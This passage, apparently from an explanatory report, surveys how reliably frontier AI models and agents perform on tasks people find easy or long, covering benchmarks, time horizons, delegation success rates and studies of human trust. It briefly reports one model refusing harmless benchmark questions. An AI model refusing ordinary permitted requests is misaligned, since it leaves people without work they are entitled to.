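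A company that always sends requests through one template can therefore test that template and largely ignore the others. If users write their own requests, it needs to test several wordings and count how many questions the model gets right in all of them. The best choice of model can also depend on whether someone checks the results. On a test of using software tools, Faghih's team found that GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly the same average accuracy across wordings. GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points more likely to succeed on all five wordings, but 6.8 points less likely to succeed on at least one. The smaller model might suit a programmer who can check each result and rephrase the request after a failure, while GPT-5.4-Mini would be safer where nobody checks.

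## Frontier models on tasks that people find easy

A company could skip much of this testing if some tasks were so easy that a model never failed at them. Someone who can add 50-digit numbers can be trusted with 20 + 30, and users may assume the same of an AI system. Researchers have checked this assumption by estimating or measuring how hard questions are for people and then testing models on them.

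### Easy questions in models from 2020 to 2023

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models, from early versions of GPT-3 to GPT-4. The five sets of questions covered sums of numbers with up to 100 digits, anagrams of 3 to 20 letters, cities, science, and practical jobs such as revising a schedule. Each question had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, representing the percentage of people who would fail it. The team based the scores mostly on simple features, such as the number of carries in a sum, and calibrated them to what people expected.

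Models did worse on questions that people expected to be harder, but even the larger models made mistakes on easy ones. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The main exception was the science set, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct, even at the lowest difficulty level.

Models trained to follow instructions were also less likely to avoid a question and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones. Errors by the model and the checker were both rare only for easy sums and a wider range of anagrams.

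"Easy" in this study means easy compared with the rest of the set. One of the city questions, with a difficulty score of 92, asks for the largest city within 27 kilometers of Toronto. A model that fails the easier questions in that set may therefore be failing questions that most people couldn't answer either. The study also left out reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures by o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models from 2024, but these examples don't show how common such failures were.

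### How Google DeepMind chose its questions

Humanity's First Exam, the source of the coffee mug question, tests much newer models, and Kelly and colleagues also gave the questions to people. They began with AI mistakes that had spread on social media, sorted them by basic skill, such as counting objects or reading a chart, and wrote new questions for each skill. A question had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts.

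The team then wrote variants of each question that tested the same skill and logic but changed details such as names, word order or the picture. In one family, the original question shows a picture of words in colored letters and asks for the color of the second letter in each word. The variants use new pictures and ask about the third letters, the vowels or each word's second consonant. The variants also had to make at least one model fail.

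Four people answered each original question with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. The researchers dropped 64 of the 315 families because fewer than three of the four people had solved the original. They removed another 115 after an audit for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. This left 136 families of four prompts, or 544 prompts, 58% of which include a picture. People answered 90.8% of the remaining original questions correctly, typically in about a minute.

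### Six attempts at each prompt

Kelly's team gave every prompt to 18 models six times, without search or other tools. If c of the six answers are correct, the scores for that prompt are:

- pass@1 = c/6, the chance that a single attempt is right;
- pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − c, 4)/C(6, 4), the chance that at least one of four attempts is right;
- pass^4 = C(c, 4)/C(6, 4), the chance that all four attempts are right.

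C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so there are C(6, 4) = 15 ways to pick four of the six attempts. If a model gets five of the six right, its pass@1 is 83%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because any four attempts include at least three correct ones. But only 5 of the 15 picks leave out the wrong answer, so its pass^4 is 33%.

| Correct out of six | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
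| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |

The family scores cover 16 attempts, four at each of the four prompts. Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the 16 is right. Family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 are right, which is the product of the four prompts' pass^4 scores. A model that gets one prompt right five times out of six and never fails the others has a family pass^4 of 33%. If it gets all four prompts right five times out of six each, its family pass^4 is about 1%, even though 83% of its answers are correct.

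### Usually right and always right

The best models rarely failed on a single attempt, but they were noticeably less likely to get a whole family right every time. These are the results for five of the 18 models.

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
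| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, had the lowest. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts but 29 points behind on family pass^4. Some of that gap comes from refusals, which count as failures. Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, although the questions are harmless. If those refusals had counted as correct, its family pass^4 would have been 67.4%.

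Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail these tasks, it is rarely because they lack the ability. They cite family pass@4, which was at least 99.3% for each of the 12 best models. But that score is too lenient to support the conclusion, because a model passes a family of four prompts with one correct answer in 16, even if it always fails the other three prompts. On average, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times.

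GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 and pass^4 are almost equal, so it solved nearly every prompt either every time or never. Asking again can expose an error when the answer changes between attempts, but GPT-6.2 Astra would usually fail the same prompt again.

The exam doesn't show that people are more reliable than these models. On single attempts, each of the 12 best models scored above 90.8%, which was people's score on the original questions. Nobody asked people to answer whole families repeatedly. A person with an independent 90.8% chance of success on each attempt would get all 16 right only 21% of the time. The models' overall error rate is no higher than people's, so their errors are surprising because of which questions they fail.

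Reliability is also improving quickly. Family pass^4 rose from 54.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 86.9% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. While writing the prompts, the researchers tried to make other models fail, but not any of these four.

### Pictures and extra reasoning

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, partly because most of the prompts have pictures. But models also did worse on those prompts. The nine best models had a family pass^4 of 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with pictures. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

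In 40% of failures, the model's answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, which would be hard to notice without redoing the task. In another 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question, such as a well-known riddle, and overlooked the detail that had changed. Claude Fable 5.2 classified the errors, although it was also one of the models tested. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the classification and chose the same main cause 84% of the time.

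More reasoning before answering helped much more with text than with pictures. The table shows family pass^4 for Gemini 4 Carbon at two settings.

| | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and symbols | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Reasoning and language | 63.1% | 83.7% |
| Space and position | 67.9% | 73.1% |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% |

The same pattern held on average across the 18 models. High effort raised family pass^4 by 28.5 points on following unusual constraints but by only 1.9 points on counting objects. This is probably because working step by step lets a model catch a slip in a procedure but doesn't help it recover a detail it misread in the picture.

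Mathematics and symbols were Gemini 4 Carbon's most reliable category at high effort and its least reliable at low effort. A company that tests the model at high effort and then switches to a cheaper setting could therefore see reliability fall most on the tasks that had tested best.

### What one failure says about similar questions

The four prompts in a family test the same skill, so a model that lacks the skill should fail all of them. Kelly and colleagues measured how far this was true with an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in a model's results that lies between families:

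ICC = between-family variance / (between-family variance + within-family variance).

This is the correlation of 0.09 to 0.20 given in the first section for the 12 best models. A value near 0 means that prompts in the same family are no more alike than prompts from different families.

This can be turned into the conditional probabilities from the first section. If a model is right with probability p on each of two prompts, and its results on them have a correlation of ρ, then

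M(B | A) = p + ρ(1 − p).

If p = 95% and ρ = 0.15, success on one prompt raises the chance of success on another in its family from 95% to only 95.8%, so model task similarity is less than one percentage point. Failure is more informative because it raises the chance of failing the other prompt from 5% to 19%, though the model would still get that prompt right about four times out of five.

GPT-6.2 Astra's result on a prompt was a good guide to its result when the prompt was repeated, but a poor one when the prompt was changed slightly. If the model's errors were spread randomly across all attempts, it would get all 16 attempts in a family right about 70% of the time. If it always got the same result on the same prompt, but its results on different prompts were unrelated, the figure would be about 91%. The actual figure was 92.4%, close to the second case.

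Models from different companies also tended to fail the same prompts. In one family of four spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it were wrong. The other three prompts produced 11 wrong answers in total. The variant most models failed had passed the audit, but people answered only the original questions, so it may be harder for people too.

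The low correlation may also result partly from how the team chose the prompts. An ICC depends on how much families differ from one another, and the team excluded questions that none of its test models failed. Everyday tasks probably include many that a model always gets right and some that it always gets wrong, so success on one task could be better evidence about a similar task than it was in this exam.

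### Human difficulty as a guide

In Zhou's study, people's sense of difficulty was a useful guide to where models would fail. But in Humanity's First Exam, the kinds of question that people found harder were generally easier for models (rank correlation −0.64). People got 76% of the original questions about mathematics and symbols right, compared with an average of 98% for models. On the original questions about vision, people got 84% right and models averaged 83%. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right.

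These findings are compatible because Zhou and colleagues compared questions of the same kind, such as short and long sums, while the exam's correlation is across different kinds of question. How hard people find a question could be a better guide to model performance within one kind of task than across kinds, where it could be a bad one. If so, someone could reasonably expect a model to do better on short sums than on long ones, but not expect it to count objects correctly because it can solve logic puzzles.

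The exam can't properly test whether models do worse on the questions that people find harder within a kind of task. Models did no better on questions that all four people had solved (89%) than on those that three had solved (93%). But one person's mistake is weak evidence that a question is harder, and the team had removed the questions that people found most difficult.

The reversal between kinds is also uncertain, because the human figures cover all 315 original questions while the model figures cover only the 136 left after filtering. But the five models used to write the questions showed the same order on all 315, so the difference in question sets probably doesn't explain the reversal.

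A more serious problem is that every question had to make a model fail. In areas where models are strong, such as arithmetic, a question writer may need a longer or trickier question, which is also harder for a person without a calculator. A simple picture may be enough where models are weak. This could make people look worse at the tasks that models do well, even if ordinary questions would show no such pattern.

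Selection also means that the failure rates don't describe everyday use. The team wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models. Of the 18 models evaluated, 16 came out after the team had finished collecting prompts, so they weren't direct targets, but they may share the earlier models' weaknesses. Answers from the evaluated models also influenced the audit and the choice of which variants to drop. Google released the exam with a three-week public contest offering $50,000 in prizes for more tasks that leading models still get wrong, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). Tasks found this way can help developers locate weaknesses, but they won't show how common those weaknesses are.

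### Pictures that take more than one look

The gap between people and models is much larger on ActiveVision, the July 2026 test by Zhang and colleagues. Its 17 tasks are of three kinds. Some require scanning a whole picture, for example to count the separate fields in an aerial photograph. Others require following a path, such as a rope that crosses itself, and listing the labels along it. The rest require comparing details, such as finding every patch of cloth with the same outline as a template. A program draws each layout, so the correct answer is known, and an image generator turns the drawing into a realistic picture.

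Three people answered 85 items from 17 tasks, taking about half a minute per item. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models tested, solved nine items and failed every item in 11 of the tasks. It solved two items when it didn't receive their pictures. Increasing its reasoning effort from none to the maximum multiplied the cost by nearly 100 but raised its accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%.

Answers had to match exactly, so these scores may count some near misses as failures. But the models' mistakes were often large. On three of the path tasks, they usually went wrong within the first two steps, and none ever listed a whole path correctly. When counting, they missed a larger share of the objects as the number of objects grew, so trial photographs of nearly empty shelves could mislead the warehouse manager.

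Zhang and colleagues also tested three AI agents that could write and run their own image-processing code. The agents solved 24.7% to 50.6% of the items, taking 12 to 15 minutes and costing between $2.74 and $7.63 per item. Code helped most with comparing details and much less with following paths. In one maze, an agent's code classified a shadowed hedge as a corridor, and the agent accepted the resulting path. A person could have seen the mistake at a glance in the agent's own marked-up image.

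Tools also changed which model did best, so a ranking of models without tools would have been a poor guide to which one to use as an agent. Claude Fable 5 solved only 3.5% of the items without code, fewer than GPT-5.5, but as an agent it solved 50.6%, more than GPT-5.5's 37.6%.

The researchers designed ActiveVision's tasks so that a short description of the picture would not be enough to answer, and each task has only five items, so the benchmark doesn't represent pictures in general. The scores also predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4, and nobody appears to have published newer ones. They may well be out of date, since family pass^4 on the vision questions in Humanity's First Exam rose from 30.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. However, newer models still have trouble with difficult pictures. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) asked models 161 questions about scientific images,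 three times each, and let them run code and inspect the images. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, got 103 right all three times. These questions need scientific knowledge, so they don't test what people find easy.

GPT-5.5 was tested on both Humanity's First Exam and ActiveVision, which allows a rough comparison between two sets of tasks that people find easy. People scored 90.8% on the exam's original questions and 96.1% on ActiveVision, where they also worked faster. GPT-5.5 was right on 84.5% of single attempts on the exam and 10.6% on ActiveVision. The exam's text-only questions can't explain the gap, because even if GPT-5.5 answered all of them correctly, it was still right on at least 73% of its attempts at the questions with pictures. Someone who had watched it answer those questions and judged by human difficulty would have had no reason to expect it to fail about nine out of ten items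 on ActiveVision.

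## AI agents on tasks sorted by how long people take

The questions in Humanity's First Exam typically took people about a minute, but companies also give AI agents work that would take a person hours. The best-known measure of how well agents do such work sorts tasks by how long they take people. METR, which ran the trials with programmers described earlier, introduced this measure, called the time horizon, in March 2025. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a task takes people when the agent succeeds at it half the time.

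### From human working times to a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals attempt the tasks with generally the same instructions and tools as the agents. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For example, if one person took one hour and another took four, the human time would be two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR lacked valid times for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

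Each agent attempts every task six times. METR then fits a curve to its results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means that success falls faster each time the task length doubles. When p is 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). For an invented agent with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.7, the curve gives:

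| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |

A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that people can safely give the agent two-hour tasks. If delegation is worthwhile only above 90% success, as it was for the warehouse manager, the limit for this agent is tasks that take people about 14 minutes. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

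### Whether human time tracks difficulty for agents

The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents, but METR's own results show that this holds only on average. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would have succeeded in all six attempts on fewer than 2% of the tasks. The time people take roughly predicted how many of these tasks the agent could do, but not which ones.

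METR's curve is built on the assumption that difficulty for AI rises by the same amount with every doubling of the time people take. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 26 AI systems, using a curve that estimates the size of each increase from the data. Human time was a good indicator of difficulty overall, but difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

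The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through METR's calculations in a forum post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were wrong by as much as individual people differ. The data are therefore better evidence of how fast agents are improving than of what any one agent can do.

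Human time is a much worse guide to what agents can do when comparing different kinds of work. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. An agent that completes two-hour software tasks half the time would complete screen tasks of only one to three minutes at the same rate. Even within software, task length can fail to predict success. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a task in SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, and a model's success at it, though price should roughly follow the hours an engineer needs. The METR researcher who wrote the note still doesn't know why there was no correlation.

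### Running out of long tasks

METR's tasks have become too short for the best agents. In December 2025 it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to the January note, writing tasks and timing people on them is very expensive, and METR lacked tasks longer than two hours. *How to game the METR plot*, another forum post, counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for models at the time. Most were cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning exercises, which AI companies were already training their models to do.

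METR published an update on November 20, 2026, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update added more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

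Such tasks are closer to what researchers do, but they make a time horizon harder to interpret. No program can score a new test design, so the result depends on who judges it. If a model can't produce a single useful design, the task may be hard for it for some reason other than how long a person would take.

### OpenAI's researchers and their agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company measured agents on tasks its own staff gave them. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded at each task, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could overstate the agents' success rate if their messiest work is also the hardest to judge.

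A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of November 18, used an updated method. Agents completed these shares of tasks without human help, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded less often on longer tasks in both months, as METR's method assumes. The improvement over time is harder to interpret, because researchers chose what to delegate. They may have learned which tasks agents could do, or become more willing to hand over harder ones, and OpenAI warns that the figures don't isolate changes in capability. Agents also completed some tasks with human help. In the September data, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

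Success also varied with the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks in writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. EconoTimes doesn't give task lengths for these two rates, so the gap may partly reflect differences in length.

By a rough calculation, task length alone could explain success rates of 79% and 25% if the tasks took people about 18 minutes and about 12 hours, respectively. This assumes that success kept falling with each doubling of human time as it did between the two bands in October. Checking on a training run could easily take 18 minutes, but 12 hours seems long for a typical coding request, so the kind of work probably matters too, though these figures aren't enough to measure how much.

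These rates are far below what METR's horizons might suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. His extrapolation from METR's data puts the best models at 26.7 hours on September 1, while his estimate from OpenAI's data is about 12 minutes, a 133-fold difference. When he matched the models across the two datasets, the difference was still 33-fold.

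Part of that gap comes from comparing different things. METR had not measured these models, so Naam inferred the METR figures from their scores on other benchmarks. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, while a researcher's request may be vague or even impossible. METR also times people who are new to the project, so a task it lists as two hours may take an OpenAI researcher much less. Still, a company that used METR's horizons to decide what to delegate would probably expect too much from its agents.

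### Whole projects in the Remote Labor Index

METR's tasks and many of OpenAI's are pieces of larger work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Agents received the written brief and the input files, and trained graders compared their work with the professional's. A project counted as a success only if the agent's work satisfied the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it.

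The best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. It also reported about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

An agent may be good at most parts of a project and still fail the whole. For example, a client can't accept a building design with good drawings but the wrong dimensions. If a project had five parts and an agent had an independent 84% chance of doing each one acceptably, it would complete the project only 42% of the time. Someone who had seen it do single parts well would overestimate how often it completes whole projects.

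Even a whole project is only part of a job. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, work that requires interaction with other people, and work whose results take time to appear. The professional who had completed each project also supplied its brief, so the agent never had to find out what the client wanted. The 41.3% is therefore a success rate on well-defined projects, not the share of freelancers Fable 5.2 could replace.

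### Skills learned where a computer can check the answer

In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (2026), technology journalist Timothy B. Lee traces the unevenness to how companies train their models. He starts from the sim-to-real gap, roboticists' term for the difference between a simulation and the world it imitates. A robot can learn to walk in simulation because the floor stays still. Hammering is harder to learn this way, because if the simulation gets the forces between hand and hammer slightly wrong, the robot can learn a technique that fails with a real hammer.

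Lee argues that programming and mathematics are like walking. A computer can run a program or check a proof written in Lean, so a model can practice on a vast number of problems and get reliable feedback on each one. The skill transfers because code and proofs follow the same rules outside training. Most office work involves other people, whom nobody can simulate well. Lee therefore doubts that AI will cause massive disruption in other professions in 2027 or 2028.

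Several of METR's findings fit this account. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program. The January note adds that any task a program can grade can also be used for training, so a benchmark made of such tasks tends to overestimate performance on real work.

OpenAI's figures fit Lee's explanation less well. Agents succeeded at only 25% of tasks involving code for serving models, even though a computer can run that code. Lee could reply that the code has to work inside a large system that a training exercise doesn't reproduce. That may be right, but then to predict whether an agent will do a programming task well, users would need to know how closely its training exercises resembled the particular system, which they generally can't find out. The low horizons for screen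 tasks don't fit neatly either, since developers can simulate a computer screen. METR attributes those low horizons partly to poor perception.

The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index is stronger evidence against a broad version of Lee's argument. People judge the index's projects, many of which involve design, yet agents improved quickly. But the index leaves out work with other people, where Lee expects the gap to be widest, so his main prediction remains untested.

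### Errors of judgment

Ethan Mollick, who worked on the 2023 study of consultants, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the jaggedness of Claude Fable 5.2 "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He asked the model to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It built a website covering 35 major works, and neither he nor other AI models found major errors in it. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. The model also wrote confident readings of poems that did not take into account what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

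In interviews, OpenAI's researchers similarly criticized the agents' research judgment and what they called "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Poor judgment also seems to explain why METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. The weakness may be shrinking, since OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

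Mollick's claim is too strong if it means that simple errors have disappeared. Fable 5.2 still got 6.6% of single attempts wrong on Humanity's First Exam, where most of the models' mistakes came from misreading pictures. The success rates from OpenAI and the Remote Labor Index don't show how common each kind of failure is, because an agent that chose a poor design and one that miscounted the windows would both count as having failed.

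Someone checking the work can catch a wrong number of windows by counting again, but someone who knew nothing about Auden would have had little reason to question the model's readings of the poems. Mollick wasn't always sure whether he was seeing a weakness in the model, a difference in taste or his own failure to say what he wanted.

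## What people infer from one correct answer

Mollick found the faults in his literature course by looking through it. But someone who delegates a lot of work can check only part of it and has to infer how good the rest is. Most of the experiments described so far measured only how models perform. Vafa and colleagues studied how seeing one answer changes what a person expects of the next.

### Fixed questions and chosen questions

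In their framework, a person who sees a model's answer revises their expectations of the model, then uses it wherever they think its chance of success is above some threshold. The questions people ask a model therefore depend on what they inferred from its earlier answers.

Write t(x, f) = 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A benchmark gives each question a weight p(x) that is the same for every model, so the model's score is

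Σ p(x) t(x, f).

When people choose the questions, the weights depend on the model. Its performance in use is

Σ h(x | f) t(x, f),

where h(x | f) is the share of question x among everything people ask model f. The two mathematical models from the first section show how the formulas can disagree.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% |
| Single-variable calculus | 0% | 0% |
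| Multivariable calculus | 0% | 100% |
| Benchmark with equal numbers of each | 33% | 67% |
| What its user gives it | Arithmetic only | Equal numbers of each |
| Performance in use | 100% | 67% |

Performance in use doesn't count the work that the first model's user still does by hand. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind, answering one by hand costs $2, and a wrong answer costs L dollars. The first model saves its user $200. The second saves $600 but makes 100 errors, so its net saving is 600 − 100L dollars. The second model is more useful if an error costs less than $4. At the warehouse manager's cost of $20 per error, its user loses $1,400.

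Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible whenever one model is at least as good as another on every question, the better model fails at least one question, and the worse model gets at least one right. In their proof, a hypothetical person gives the better model only a question it fails and the worse model only a question it gets right. Whether real people choose anything like this depends on how they generalize, so the team ran a survey to find out.

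### A survey of changing beliefs

Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey named no particular model. Its 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, one covering academic and professional subjects and the other containing tasks chosen to be hard for language models.

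In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most answers did not change anyone's estimate. The researchers therefore ran the main survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained a program to predict which pairs would change beliefs, then used more of those pairs in the next stage. The seven stages produced 18,480 judgments. For another 492 pairs, the researchers asked at least eight people each and kept the majority response, which brought the total to 18,972.

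Errors changed beliefs more often than successes did. For random pairs, the program estimated the average chance of a change at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, it predicted that a right answer to a basic question about color would do little for people's confidence in a model's chemistry, while a wrong answer would be more likely to change it. One respondent explained a revision by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question". People might judge another person this way, and *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) finds that they judge AI the same way on mathematics questions.

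The program was BERT, a small language model from 2018, which the team fine-tuned on the survey. On the 492 pairs it reached an AUC of 0.81. The AUC is the chance that a predictor scores a randomly chosen pair that changed people's beliefs higher than a randomly chosen pair that didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A predictor that used only whether the model's answer was right scored 0.60, and one that also used whether the two questions came from the same task scored 0.69. The text of the questions therefore helps predict how people will generalize, which means they do it in fairly consistent ways.

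BERT would probably score below 0.81 on random pairs, because the test pairs came from the top and bottom 1% of the survey program's ranking, which left out the less clear-cut cases in between. GPT-4 scored only 0.64, and the researchers suggest that larger models may lose some of the information needed for this task. But GPT-4 saw ten examples, while BERT trained on more than 18,000. Of two Llama-2 models fine-tuned on the survey, the larger did slightly better.

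### GPT-4 at low and high stakes

The team then asked how well people's beliefs would match the results of eight actual models. For each of 500 pairs of questions, they calculated

y × b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where b is the estimated belief that the model will answer the second question correctly, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A larger α gives more weight to questions the model gets wrong. It corresponds to a person who uses the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 1 means a 50% threshold and α = 99 means a 99% threshold. The researchers scaled the average so that perfect beliefs would score 1.

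| | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds but worst at 99%, where the small model Alpaca came first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the largest models can give people false confidence, leading them to deploy these models too widely when mistakes have serious consequences.

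These scores only weakly support that conclusion. At the 99% threshold, first and last place differ by only 0.013, and the scores have no margins of error. Right answers hardly count at that threshold, so the score is close to the average disbelief on questions the model got wrong. This implies that estimated belief in success on those questions averaged a little over 60% for both Alpaca and GPT-4, so someone who insisted on 99% confidence wouldn't have used either model on a typical question it got wrong.

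GPT-4's higher accuracy could also explain its lead at 50%. If people gave every model a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, a model that was right half the time would score 0.50 and one that was right 80% of the time would score 0.56, even though people would be no better at telling which questions the second model could answer.

A different measure, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, also ranked GPT-4 first at 50% and last at 99%, so the reversal doesn't depend on one formula. But both measures use the same estimated beliefs. BERT predicted only whether a belief would change, and the team filled in the new belief from survey averages for right and wrong answers. Because GPT-4 gives more right answers, this method tends to estimate higher beliefs for it on all questions, including the ones it fails. Real users may react the same way, but nobody in the survey chose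 which questions to delegate. The models date from 2023, and people's expectations have probably changed since.

In a smaller experiment that used people's actual beliefs, respondents saw answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one, and predicted whether the same source would get another question right. Their predictions were more accurate for people. The more confident they were in a person, the more often that person was right, while for models the relation was less clear. The result is only suggestive, because the experiment covered two topics and only 15 people supplied the human answers, but it is the study's most direct evidence that habits that work for judging people work less well for models.

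### Trust carried from one task to the next

A newer experiment let people act on their beliefs. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people do three tasks with a simulated AI assistant scripted to be right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten questions, and the order of the tasks varied. For each question, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and said how likely the AI was to get the next one right.

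Participants who finished one task with 10 points more confidence in the AI began the next with 3 to 4 points more. This could be partly because some people trust AI more in general. But when the researchers left stated beliefs out of the analysis, the AI's accuracy on the previous task also predicted participants' starting belief on the next one, so experience seems to have carried over too.

Biswas and colleagues treat this carryover as irrational because the tasks were unrelated, but that seems too strict. A badly built system may be bad at everything, and the participants couldn't know that the researchers had set the accuracy for each task separately. Some carryover was a sensible guess, though it was wrong here, as it would be for any system with a jagged frontier. The result also doesn't conflict with the earlier survey, where most single answers changed nothing, because these participants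 had seen ten answers before moving on.

Within a task, beliefs moved in the right direction but about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. The researchers had asked each participant how one right or wrong answer would change their belief, and used the replies to work out how firmly they held it. If a belief m is worth n earlier observations, the first answer should change it by

(result − m) / (n + 1),

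where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a belief of 70% worth four observations, an error should lower it by 14 points and a success should raise it by 6. People who moved half as far would shift by 7 and 3. The example also shows that reacting more to errors than to successes can be reasonable, because an error is more surprising to someone who expects success.

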